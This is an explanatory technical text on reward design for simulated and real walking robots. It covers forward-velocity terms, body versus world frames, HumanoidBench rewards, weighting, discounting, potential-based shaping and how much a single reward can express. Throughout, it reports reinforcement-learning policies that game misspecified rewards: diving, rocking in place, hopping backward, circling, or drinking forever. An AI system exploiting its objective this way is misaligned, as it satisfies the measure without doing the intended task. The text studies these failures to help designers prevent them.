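In Humanoid-v5 the stopping rule requires only that the torso stay between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high. This excludes crawling and lying down but permits hopping, sidestepping, walking backward and leaning at any angle that keeps the torso high enough. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, the documentation for a similar simulated body, has stricter rules. An attempt also ends if the head drops below 0.7 metres or the torso tilts more than about 78 degrees from upright (a vertical component below 0.2). These rules still allow many strange gaits.

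### Direction, speed and the cost of going backward

A designer who has settled on the centre of mass still has to decide what counts as forward and how fast is fast enough.

The program can measure speed along one direction, as above, or horizontal speed in any direction, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$. A robot that runs whole laps of a circle earns zero total reward under the unlimited forward term, because it ends where it began, but under the any-direction version it earns as much as a robot that goes straight at the same speed.

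ManiSkill has code for both. Its walking task uses velocity along $x$. The any-direction version appears in disabled code for a harder task in which the robot starts in a random orientation. It makes sense there because the designer may only care that the robot gets up and moves.

The reward can also either keep growing with speed or stop growing at a target speed. The Humanoid-v5 reward keeps growing, so a robot that can run at 6 m/s without falling gets more reward for running than for walking. If it sometimes falls, whether running is still better depends on how often. ManiSkill uses a scaled-down copy of that reward for its running task, but its walking reward reaches its maximum at 1 m/s. The walking term is also never negative, so a robot moving backward gets the same zero as one standing still.

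The floor at zero undoes the cancellation. The table below gives the average score per step for some invented motions, before any weights, alive bonuses or posture terms.

| Motion | Velocity along $x$, no limits | Velocity along $x$, limited to 0–1 | Horizontal speed, limited to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight at 1 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs straight at 3 m/s | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates between 2 m/s and standing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
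| Walks in a circle at 1 m/s | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Rocks forward and back at 1 m/s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The upper limit removes the incentive to sprint and makes steady walking score higher than lurching. The lower limit, however, rewards a robot for rocking in place, because the forward half of each swing earns points and the backward half doesn't subtract any.

A simple repair is to keep the upper limit and drop the lower one, which makes the term $\min(v_x, 1)$. This never exceeds $v_x$, so its sum never exceeds the sum of the unlimited term, which depends only on net displacement. Rocking and circling therefore earn nothing again.

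Many designers use the floor because they multiply the speed term by posture terms, and a negative speed would make worse posture score higher. A robot moving backward at 1 m/s with perfect posture would get −1, while one moving backward at the same speed with terrible posture would get close to 0.

### The quadruped that dived

Velocity also depends on which axes the program uses. In the *world frame*, the $x$ axis is fixed to the room, while in the *body frame*, it points from the robot's back to its front and turns with the robot. Body-frame velocity suits a robot that somebody steers, because "forward" then means the direction the robot is facing. It also suits a robot that relies only on its own sensors.

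In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes, indoors on mats and a mattress and outdoors on bark, grass and a hiking trail. A tracking system could measure the robot's speed indoors, but outdoors they relied on an estimate from its onboard sensors, which was less accurate and consistently too low.

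Early experiments rewarded the robot for forward velocity measured in its own frame. The robot dived onto its head, because once its nose pointed at the ground, falling quickly counted as high forward velocity.

An invented case shows the size of the error. Suppose the robot has pitched down 60 degrees and is moving across the floor at 0.5 m/s while falling at 1.5 m/s. Its body axis points half forward and mostly down, so the body-frame reading is

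$$0.5 \cos 60^\circ + 1.5 \sin 60^\circ \approx 0.25 + 1.30 = 1.55 \text{ m/s}.$$

The reading is three times the robot's real progress across the floor, and most of it comes from the fall.

Smith and colleagues fixed the problem by projecting the forward velocity onto the ground plane. Two calculations fit that description, and they give different answers here. Taking the component of the robot's full velocity along its heading on the floor gives 0.5 m/s, the true value. Multiplying the body-frame reading by the cosine of the pitch gives 1.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77 m/s, which still includes some of the robot's falling speed. Anyone who borrows the fix can run a case like this through the code to check which calculation it uses.

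The published set-up also ends an attempt when the robot pitches or rolls by more than 30 degrees, so a 60-degree dive could not last long. But this rule doesn't remove the cause of the problem, and at 30 degrees the same motion already measures 1.18 m/s in the body frame.

A projection onto the floor doesn't prevent circling as long as "forward" still follows the robot's heading, because a robot walking in a circle is always moving the way it faces. Smith and colleagues subtract a penalty for turning, 0.1 times the square of the turning rate in radians per second. This discourages spinning on the spot much more than walking in wide circles. A robot that walks at 1 m/s around a circle with a radius of 2 metres turns at 0.5 radians per second, so it loses 0.025 per step out of a possible 1.

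The researchers also set the reward to 0 whenever no foot touched the ground, because people kept picking the robot up to stop it leaving the training area. Without some such rule, the robot would have been rewarded for whatever its legs were doing while a person carried it forward. As described, the rule would also withhold reward whenever a gait lifted all four feet off the ground at once.

### A printed formula worth checking

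The speed reward in *A Walk in the Park* uses a target band. If $v_t$ is now the target speed and $v_x$ the forward speed, the printed formula is

$$r_v = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } v_t \le v_x \le 2v_t \\ 0 & \text{for } v_x \le -v_t \text{ or } v_x \ge 4v_t \\ 1 - \dfrac{|v_x - v_t|}{2v_t} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It helps to put some numbers in.

| Forward speed | Reward as printed |
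|---|---|
| Backward at half the target | 0.25 |
| Zero | 0.5 |
| At the target | 1 |
| Twice the target | 1 |
| Just above twice the target | 0.5 |
| Three times the target | 0 |
| Just below four times the target | −0.5 |
| Four times the target | 0 |

Standing still earns half the maximum reward, and backing away slowly still earns some. This looks deliberate, because the text describes a reward that declines linearly to 0 outside the band, and the slope is gentle enough that zero speed falls halfway down. The gentle slope may even have helped training. At the start, the robot mostly shuffled and edged backward, all of which would have scored the same if the reward were 0 at zero speed and below. Under this reward, the robot scores higher by edging backward more slowly.

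The reward behaves more oddly at high speeds. It drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the robot passes twice the target speed, goes negative beyond three times the target, and jumps back up to 0 at four times. A robot moving at 3.9 times the target could therefore increase its reward by speeding up.

None of that matches a linear decline to 0, but the formula would match if, above the band, it measured the distance from $2v_t$ instead of $v_t$. The reward would then fall smoothly from 1 at twice the target speed to 0 at four times. So the printed formula may contain a slip that the program never had. Smith and colleagues released their code, which can be checked before concluding that the robot trained on a faulty reward. The code is also a better source to copy from than the printed formula. In practice the difference may hardly matter, since a robot that had to work to reach its target speed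 would seldom have gone twice as fast.

### Walking and crawling without doing either

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a target speed. It has 27 simulated tasks for a Unitree H1 humanoid with two dexterous hands. The robot receives 61 motor commands 50 times a second, 42 of them for the hands. In the walking task, it should keep its forward speed close to 1 m/s without falling.

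The formulas use a function written $\text{tol}$, for "tolerance". It returns 1 when a quantity lies in a chosen range and less the further the quantity is outside. The walking reward is

$$R_{\text{walk}} = \text{height} \times \text{upright} \times e \times \text{tol}(v_x \ge 1).$$

*Height* is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 metres up. *Upright* is 1 when the torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical. The effort term $e$ is 1 when the motors do nothing and never falls below 0.8, however hard they work.

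Multiplying the terms prevents a robot from collecting most of the points by standing still, as it could under the Humanoid-v5 reward. But the formula still has no term for feet, knees, arms or the direction the robot faces. A robot that keeps its head up and its torso roughly vertical while moving at 1 m/s earns at least 0.8 per step, even if it thrashes every joint as hard as it can. Over a full rollout of 1,000 steps, it earns at least 800, which is above the usual success threshold of 700.

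In the crawling task, the robot should move through a tunnel at about 1 m/s. Sferrazza and colleagues print that reward as a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{crawl}} = \text{tunnel} \times (0.1\,e + 0.25\,\text{low height} + 0.25\,\text{orientation} + 0.4\,\text{speed})$$

The tunnel term is 1 inside the tunnel's width and 0 outside. A robot that gets into a perfect crawling position and stays there can collect 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6 per step, or 600 per rollout, with no credit for speed. If it also rocks back and forth so that the speed term is at its maximum half the time, its total approaches 800.

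*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had people watch videos of 67 policies trained on these two tasks and rate how natural each one looked. The policies came from its comparison of automated search methods, in which language models wrote the training rewards. Nine of the 67 earned more than 75% of the *reference reward*, the reward that comes with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Across both tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

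The study had only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings would be weak evidence on a subtle question, such as whether a slight limp looks natural. But these robots were flailing wildly, and it is hard to imagine a larger panel calling that a normal walk.

A better objection is that the learned policies were trained on rewards written by language models, so those rewards might be to blame rather than the benchmark's. To test this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well on the reference reward as the nine learned policies.

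This is unsurprising given the formulas. For crawling, even the motionless robot may pass the 75% threshold in *A Bird's-Eye View*. The paper compares human ratings with returns on a scale where 700 counts as 100%. If the threshold uses the same scale, it equals a return of 525, and a robot holding a perfect crawling pose without moving could get 600.

The backward hop also helps to show which frame the walking reward uses to measure forward velocity. Sferrazza and colleagues describe the task using velocity along the room's $x$ axis, but their appendix defines $v_x$ in the robot's body frame. A robot that faces backward while travelling along the $x$ axis has negative forward velocity in its own frame, so it should score badly under the appendix's definition. The hop's high score suggests that the program uses the world frame. That choice prevents the kind of dive that the A1 learned, but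 it ignores which way the robot faces.

The walking reward is mainly under-specified. An ordinary walk at 1 m/s would also score close to the maximum, so the reward does little to steer training towards it and away from a backward hop. The crawling reward can even rank a worse behaviour above a better one. If credit for speed rises in proportion to speed, a robot that crawls through the tunnel at 0.25 m/s earns at most 0.7 per step, less than a robot that rocks vigorously and never leaves.

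A separate task metric can reveal some of these failures. *A Bird's-Eye View* also scores these tasks by mean forward speed as a share of 1 m/s. A robot rocking in place should have a mean forward speed near zero, so a high reward with a low metric would reveal the problem. The backward hopper would pass both, so someone has to watch the video to catch it.

### Limiting the actions instead

People usually respond to an ugly gait by adding terms for aspects of walking that the velocity doesn't measure. osrbot's *Design Notes*, from an open-source walking project, list several such adjustments, including more reward for alternating the hips and for time the feet spend in the air, and a penalty for uneven knees. Smith and colleagues mention earlier work that used reward functions with tens of terms.

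Their own result is the best reason not to assume that all of this is necessary. The A1 trained with only the target-speed term and the turning penalty, and they report that its gaits looked natural. It learned to walk in all four runs on flat ground, with less than 17 minutes of data. After ten minutes it was taking large steps but losing its balance, and after fifteen it had settled into a more cautious walk.

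The paper credits the choice of state and actions. The policy outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints instead of commanding the motors directly. Each target must stay close to a standing pose, within about 0.2 radians (11 degrees) either way for one joint in each leg and 0.4 radians (23 degrees) for the other two. A robot with those limits can't fold its legs over its back or slide along with one leg hooked behind another. The limits rule out most of the strange solutions that a velocity reward would permit.

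The standing pose also mattered. They used one set of default angles in simulation, but a different set led to fewer failures on the real robot. They also had to tune the damping, which controls how strongly the joints resist fast movement. Too little made the simulated robot unstable, and too much kept it from reaching the target speed. These choices are part of the specification too, but they are made outside the reward function, so someone auditing only the reward would miss them.

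When Smith and colleagues tested the robot in simulation without the limits, it made no progress. This is strong evidence that the limits made learning possible, but weaker evidence that they made the gait natural. The comparison measured speed, and the robot without limits never learned to move, so it had no gait to compare. The researchers also relied on their own judgement that the gaits looked natural.

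A four-legged robot is also an easier case, because it is stable when standing and uses its 12 joints almost entirely for walking. The HumanoidBench robot can fall in any direction, and it has arms and hands that the walking reward hardly constrains. Narrow limits on the arm joints might well stop the flailing. But other tasks require the same robot to open doors and unload trucks, so the designer would have to lift the limits for those tasks. Even for walking, legs that can't move far from a standing pose may be unable to step over a toy on the floor.

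## Combining several terms into one number

Smith and colleagues needed only two reward terms for their four-legged robot. Most designers use more, but a standard learning algorithm accepts only one number per step. Programs usually combine the terms in a weighted sum, multiplying each term by a weight and adding the results. Researchers call any method of combining several terms into one number *scalarization*.

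### Weights as exchange rates

Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* documents a version of the simulated humanoid that keeps two measures separate, forward velocity and control cost. According to the documentation, weights of 1.25 and 0.1 turn the pair back into the Humanoid-v5 reward. (The pair has no separate entry for the alive bonus or the contact cost, so anyone relying on that equivalence should check the code.) If $v_x$ is the forward velocity in metres per second and $e$ is the sum of the squared motor commands, the weighted sum is

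$$r = 1.25\,v_x - 0.1\,e.$$

Dividing one weight by the other shows that an extra 1 m/s of speed is worth 12.5 extra units of $e$. Since $e$ can't exceed 2.72 on this robot, favoring speed almost always gives a higher reward.

Suppose one gait moves at 2 m/s with $e = 2$, and a smoother one moves at 1.8 m/s with $e = 0.5$. The first earns 2.3 per step and the second 2.2. If the designer doubles the effort weight to 0.2, the totals become 2.1 and 2.15, so the smoother gait scores higher. The ranking changes at a weight of about 0.17. A designer who has watched both gaits and knows which is better can use this calculation to set the weight.

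The exchange rate applies to the quantity in the formula, which here is the square of each motor command. Raising one command from 0 to 0.1 therefore lowers the reward by 0.001 points, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by 0.007.

Only the ratios between weights matter. Knox notes that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. Adding the same constant to every step also leaves them unchanged if all rollouts from a given state have the same length. The humanoid's rollouts end when it falls, so its constant bonus of 5 per step penalizes falling.

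Some published reward functions imply surprising trade-offs between their terms. Knox's slides include a 2019 reward by Min and colleagues for a self-driving car. At each step, the car gets from 0 points at 40 km/h up to 1 point at 80 km/h. It gains 0.5 for overtaking, loses 0.25 for changing lanes and loses 10 for a collision. Ten steps at 80 km/h therefore offset a collision. If the car pulls out, passes another car and pulls back in, the two lane-change penalties cancel the overtaking bonus (0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0).

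### Fourteen terms for a humanoid

Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a single policy to make a Unitree G1 humanoid stand, walk and run. Their diagram of the reward names 14 terms and leaves out others:

- **Task:** following the commanded linear velocity and the commanded turning velocity.
- **Gait:** foot contact while walking, standing and running (three terms), straight knees, stability, deceleration, short ground contact, push-off, angular momentum and arm energy.
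- **Regulation:** motor torque and the height of the robot's base.

Fourteen weights set the trade-off between every pair of terms, 91 pairs in all. For example, they determine how much extra push-off makes up for a bent knee, which few designers would think to ask.

A single term can contain a weight of its own. To encourage a natural arm swing, Peng and colleagues use

$$R = -L_{\text{total}}^2 - 0.4\,(L_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{right}})^2,$$

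where each $L$ is an angular momentum around the vertical axis, for the whole body, the left arm and the right arm. When one arm swings forward and the other swings back, both twist the body the same way, so the second part of the formula is small. Suppose the legs contribute 3 units of twist. If each arm contributes −1.5, the reward is 0, its maximum. If one arm contributes −3 and the other hangs still, the reward is −0.4 × 9 = −3.6. If neither arm moves, it is −9. With a weight above 1 instead of 0.4, keeping both arms still would score higher than that one-armed swing.

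Terms can also cancel each other out. If pushing off harder earns 0.3 from the push-off term and loses 0.3 through the torque penalty, the total stays the same, so these terms don't train the policy to push off harder or softer. Terms for different gaits conflict more, because a standing robot should keep its feet planted and a running one should barely touch the ground. Peng and colleagues call this *reward interference*. Their program works out which gait the robot should be using, then switches off the terms for the others.

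One term can also outweigh the rest, often because it adds a small reward at every step. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a bicycle that should stay upright and reach a distant goal. If the reward is 0.1 per step for balancing, at ten steps a second, and 100 for arriving, then riding around for 100 seconds gives as much reward as arriving. If turning toward the goal also risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep circling.

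A term's weight is a poor guide to whether the term will dominate. The humanoid's contact cost has by far the smallest weight, but one hard impact can subtract twice the alive bonus from the reward. Comparing each term's total over a typical rollout is a better guide.

### The discount factor is a price too

The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one, so changing it can change which behaviour scores highest even when every weight stays the same.

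Take a robot that acts 50 times a second. It can sprint, earning 3 points per step for two seconds before it falls and earns nothing more. Or it can walk, earning 1 point per step indefinitely. The two returns are

$$G_{\text{sprint}} = 3\,\frac{1-\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{walk}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | Sprint and fall | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 190 | 100 |
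| 0.999 | 286 | 1,000 |

The best behaviour changes at about $\gamma = 0.996$. Knox distinguishes the discount factor in the task definition, which determines how good a policy is, from the one in the learning algorithm, which engineers lower to make training more stable. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithm's value is usually 0.99 or less, which is below this threshold. A designer could therefore choose sensible weights by comparing undiscounted totals, then train with a discount factor that makes the sprint score higher. For tasks that end, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the task definition.

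### Paying for progress only once

Shaping terms are harder to weight, because they should guide the policy without changing which policy is best.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

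Suppose the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the goal is far away, and each metre of progress earns 1 point. On each lap the bicycle earns 60 points for getting 60 metres closer to the goal and loses none for getting 60 metres farther away. Seventeen laps therefore earn 1,020 points for progress, while a straight ride to a goal a kilometre away earns 1,000.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to four positions in a row leading to a goal. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, a step toward the goal adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. Going straight there earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Going one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can always increase its total by repeating this loop once more before it reaches the goal.

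The repair is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward step now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step earns −1 − 3 = −4. A lap of one step forward and one step back therefore earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

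To see that this works for every route, add up the shaping rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, as the positions did in the humanoid's forward reward. If the potential is 0 wherever a rollout ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping then changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and near-best policies stay near-best.

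The guarantee has conditions:

- The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the return.
- The potential must be 0 at every ending. Without discounting, any other value works too, as long as it is the same at every ending.
- If the task never ends, $\gamma$ must be below 1 and the potential must stay within bounds, so that the last term shrinks to nothing.

A time limit can break the second condition. If the program stops a rollout while the agent is still on its way, the final potential stays in the sum and rewards the agent for where it stopped. The humanoid's forward reward is intentionally designed to keep this final term. Without discounting, it is a difference in potential that includes the final position, so it can define a goal rather than only guide the robot toward one.

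Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions. Later work has weakened that assumption. A bonus that doesn't fit the formula can therefore be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to show this for that task.

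The theorem covers which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Knox warns that people often overlook its assumptions, including that the learner stores a separate value for each state in a table. A neural network approximates those values, so shaping can still change which policy training produces.

A good potential estimates the return the agent can still expect from each state. If the estimate were perfect, the agent would need to look only one step ahead. For a grid in which 80% of moves succeed and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8.

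*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but its terms were much less sensitive to scaling and so easier to tune. The proof suggests this is because multiplying a potential by ten doesn't change which policy is best, while multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten changes its weight relative to every other term.

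### Alternatives to a weighted sum

Some choices are out of reach for any set of weights. Suppose a designer has three gaits to choose from, with these invented measurements:

| Gait | Speed | Peak joint load, as a share of the safe limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 0.4 m/s | 20% |
| Walk | 1.2 m/s | 70% |
| Run | 3.0 m/s | 110% |

The designer wants the walk. If the reward is speed minus $w$ times load, the run scores highest for any $w$ below about 2.9 and the shuffle scores highest above that. No value of $w$ makes the walk score highest, so the designer can't get it by retuning $w$.

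**A hard constraint** that keeps the load under 100% does select the walk, because the walk is the fastest gait that meets it. The designer has to justify a specific limit, and the robot gets no extra reward for staying well below it. Training also needs an algorithm that can handle constraints.

The standard formal version of such a limit, a *constrained Markov decision process*, limits the average across attempts. A robot that runs in eight attempts out of nine and shuffles in the ninth has an average load of exactly 100%, so it satisfies the constraint even though it overloads its joints in most attempts. Limiting the average is reasonable for energy use, but a joint that breaks at 110% needs a limit on every attempt.

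Limits on averages can also create preferences that no weighted sum can reproduce. With the limit at 100%, the walk beats the run, because the run is over the limit. But if the robot shuffles in half of its attempts and walks or runs in the rest, both mixtures satisfy the limit. The preference then reverses, because the mixture with running is faster on average, at 1.7 m/s against 0.8. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar reversal to show that such constraints can conflict with maximising a single expected reward.

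**Strict priority** means minimising load first and using speed only to break ties. This selects the shuffle, or standing still if the robot is allowed to do that. Exact ties are rare between measured quantities, so speed may never affect the choice. The designer could treat loads within five percentage points as tied, but that can make the preferences circular. Suppose three gaits have loads of 28%, 24% and 20%, and the gaits with higher loads are faster. The first beats the second on speed, and the second beats the third on speed, but the third beats the first on load because their loads are too far apart to tie.

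**A multiplied gate** scales one term by another, as in the walking reward of HumanoidBench. Suppose the gate is 1 up to 50% load and falls steadily to 0 at 100%. Multiplying it by speed gives 0.4 for the shuffle, 0.72 for the walk and 0 for the run, so the walk scores highest. The drawback is that when the gate is 0, the other term no longer affects the reward. A robot at 110% load and one at 200% both get 0, and neither gets any reward for reducing its load slightly.

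Switching terms on and off by gait, as Peng and colleagues do, is also a kind of gate. Their program infers the gait partly from the robot's own motion, so a policy might learn to move in a way that selects the easier set of terms. They don't report this, but anyone who uses the method should check for it.

**A vector of rewards** keeps the measures separate, as MO-Humanoid does. None of the three gaits beats another on both speed and load, so all three remain options until a person picks one. The advantage is that the person can see the results before choosing. But this can mean training many policies instead of one, and with 14 measures hardly any policy will beat another on all of them, so the person may face a very long list.

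### What a single reward can and cannot express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested this for *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state and action and sometimes the next state, but not on earlier history. The paper considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

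A smaller case shows why. A cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a bathroom, and it has a red mop and a blue mop. The owner wants a different mop used in each room but doesn't care which goes where. The program can set four rewards: $k_R$ and $k_B$ for using the red or the blue mop in the kitchen, and $b_R$ and $b_B$ for the bathroom. The two acceptable policies earn $k_R + b_B$ and $k_B + b_R$ per round. The two unacceptable ones earn $k_R + b_R$ and $k_B + b_B$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies the bathroom rewards by a constant.

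The owner can still get clean rooms by rewarding one arrangement, such as red in the kitchen, but the reward can't express that the other arrangement is just as good. This matters little here. It would matter more if another term, such as the time spent fetching a mop, should decide between them.

The usual response is to add information to the state. If the state includes the colour of the last mop used, the program can give 1 point whenever the new mop is different, and the task becomes expressible. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later showed that a simple procedure of this kind resolves the problem. The cube task's counter of consecutive steps worked the same way. However, the learner must be able to observe the added information, and the number of states grows quickly. Recording the last ten choices between two mops multiplies it by 1,024.

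Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks under nearly every setting they tried. Tasks were harder to express when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets are unlike the tasks people want done, so we can't infer much about real projects from the exact proportions. Their more useful result is an algorithm that takes a small, fully known environment and a task, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

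Bowling and colleagues identified five conditions on a designer's preferences that, under their reading of the hypothesis, are jointly necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to exist.

| Condition | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can rank any two outcomes or is indifferent between them | "I can't compare a frightened visitor with a broken vase" |
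| Transitivity | Preferences don't go in circles | Priority to lower load, with near-ties decided by speed |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option keeps their order | A limit on average load |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good as the middle one | Strict priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | "Use a different mop in each room" |

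The mop task violates the last condition because using the red mop in the kitchen reverses which mop is better in the bathroom. If only the first four conditions hold, a score for whole histories still exists, and the program can reward each step by how much it changes that score. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, just as potentials do, but the program may have to remember everything that has happened so far.

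Penalising unpredictable totals can also break the fifth condition. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is heavy enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first result, because the total is then always 1. Adding the first result to the state fixes this.

Enlarging the state doesn't help with completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a scalar reward rules out goals that a person cannot compare, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between a frightened visitor and a broken vase would prefer the broken vase if it were slightly cheaper, but someone who can't compare the two might still have no preference.

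Other formal languages have gaps too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that *linear temporal logic*, which states conditions such as "eventually reach A", can express the mop kind of ranking. So can *reward machines*, which track the stage a task has reached and change the reward accordingly. But Markov rewards can express some rankings that linear temporal logic cannot.

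Vector rewards can also handle the mops. The first number goes up by 1 for each use of the red mop and down by 1 for each use of the blue one, the second does the opposite, and both must be at least 0 after each round. Only the two acceptable arrangements pass. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector reward can pick it out, though it doesn't give an algorithm for checking its conditions in a given case.

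Abel and colleagues also describe tasks that require preferring one policy to another when the two differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can separate such policies. Bowling and colleagues don't count such a task as a goal, because they regard policies that produce identical histories as equally good. A designer may well disagree, since a robot that would stop for a child is better than one that would not, even if no child ever enters the simulated room. To train for that difference, the designer has to put a child in the simulation.

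## Revising the reward by trial and error when time is short

Engineers usually find a reward's terms and weights by trial and error rather than calculating them in advance. They write a version, train a policy on it, look at what the policy does, then change the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this loop *iterative reward design* and mentions its nickname, "graduate student descent". The nickname is a pun on gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

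Changing a weight takes a minute, but finding out whether the change helped can take much longer. The computing totals in *A Bird's-Eye View* work out to about 35 minutes of training per policy for a HumanoidBench robot on one data-centre processor. An engineer with one such processor could try about 13 rewards in an eight-hour day, not counting time to watch the results.

A single run is also weak evidence, because chance in training can make the same reward produce a good policy once and a bad one the next time. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, usually averaged ten runs for each reward they tested. At 35 minutes each, ten runs take nearly six hours. An engineer with a deadline tomorrow will probably run each reward only once, and so keep some changes that scored better by luck.

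Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. An earlier survey found trial and error in every self-driving paper it covered. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89% of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed also said their rewards were suboptimal.

### Thirty experts and one hour

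Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour each on a small task to watch them go through this loop. They adapted Singh and colleagues' grid world, with its hungry and thirsty creature, and kept the task metric, the number of steps without hunger. Each attempt lasts 200 steps, and at each step the creature can move one square, eat or drink. A meal prevents hunger for only one step, and the creature can't eat while thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step, and only drinking at the water removes it.

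The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One correct answer is easy to find, because giving 1 point for each step without hunger reproduces the metric exactly:

| State | Reward equal to the metric | One expert's final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

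The experts came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents while thinking aloud. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination. They received \$40, plus \$10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 experts worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

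Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy scored as well on the metric as the best policy for the plain reward. A reward *encodes the task* if it passes this test wherever the food and water are.

| Experts whose final reward passed | Six-by-six grid | Four-by-four grid |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water in adjacent corners | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 |
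| Food and water in opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 |

The experts tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each. All but one (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn without it. Sixteen of the 30 final rewards (53%) failed to encode the task.

The experts may not have seen their rewards fail. The program chose new corners for the food and water each time an expert trained an agent, and only a third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners, which was the hard case. An expert who trained four agents therefore had about a 20% chance of never seeing it. A reward could also seem to improve from one turn to the next because the food had moved closer.

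### A reward for drinking for ever

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under the final reward, shown in the right-hand column of the first table, is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. The reward looks reasonable because the worst state has the lowest number and the best state has the highest.

Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the small grid, and the creature drinks and then sets off for the food. With some luck, it arrives before it gets thirsty. It can then expect to eat for nine steps before it becomes thirsty and has to walk back. The sums below ignore discounting and assume that a creature that drinks at every step never gets thirsty.

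| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Becomes thirsty while eating | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| **Whole trip** | **28** | | **2.35** |
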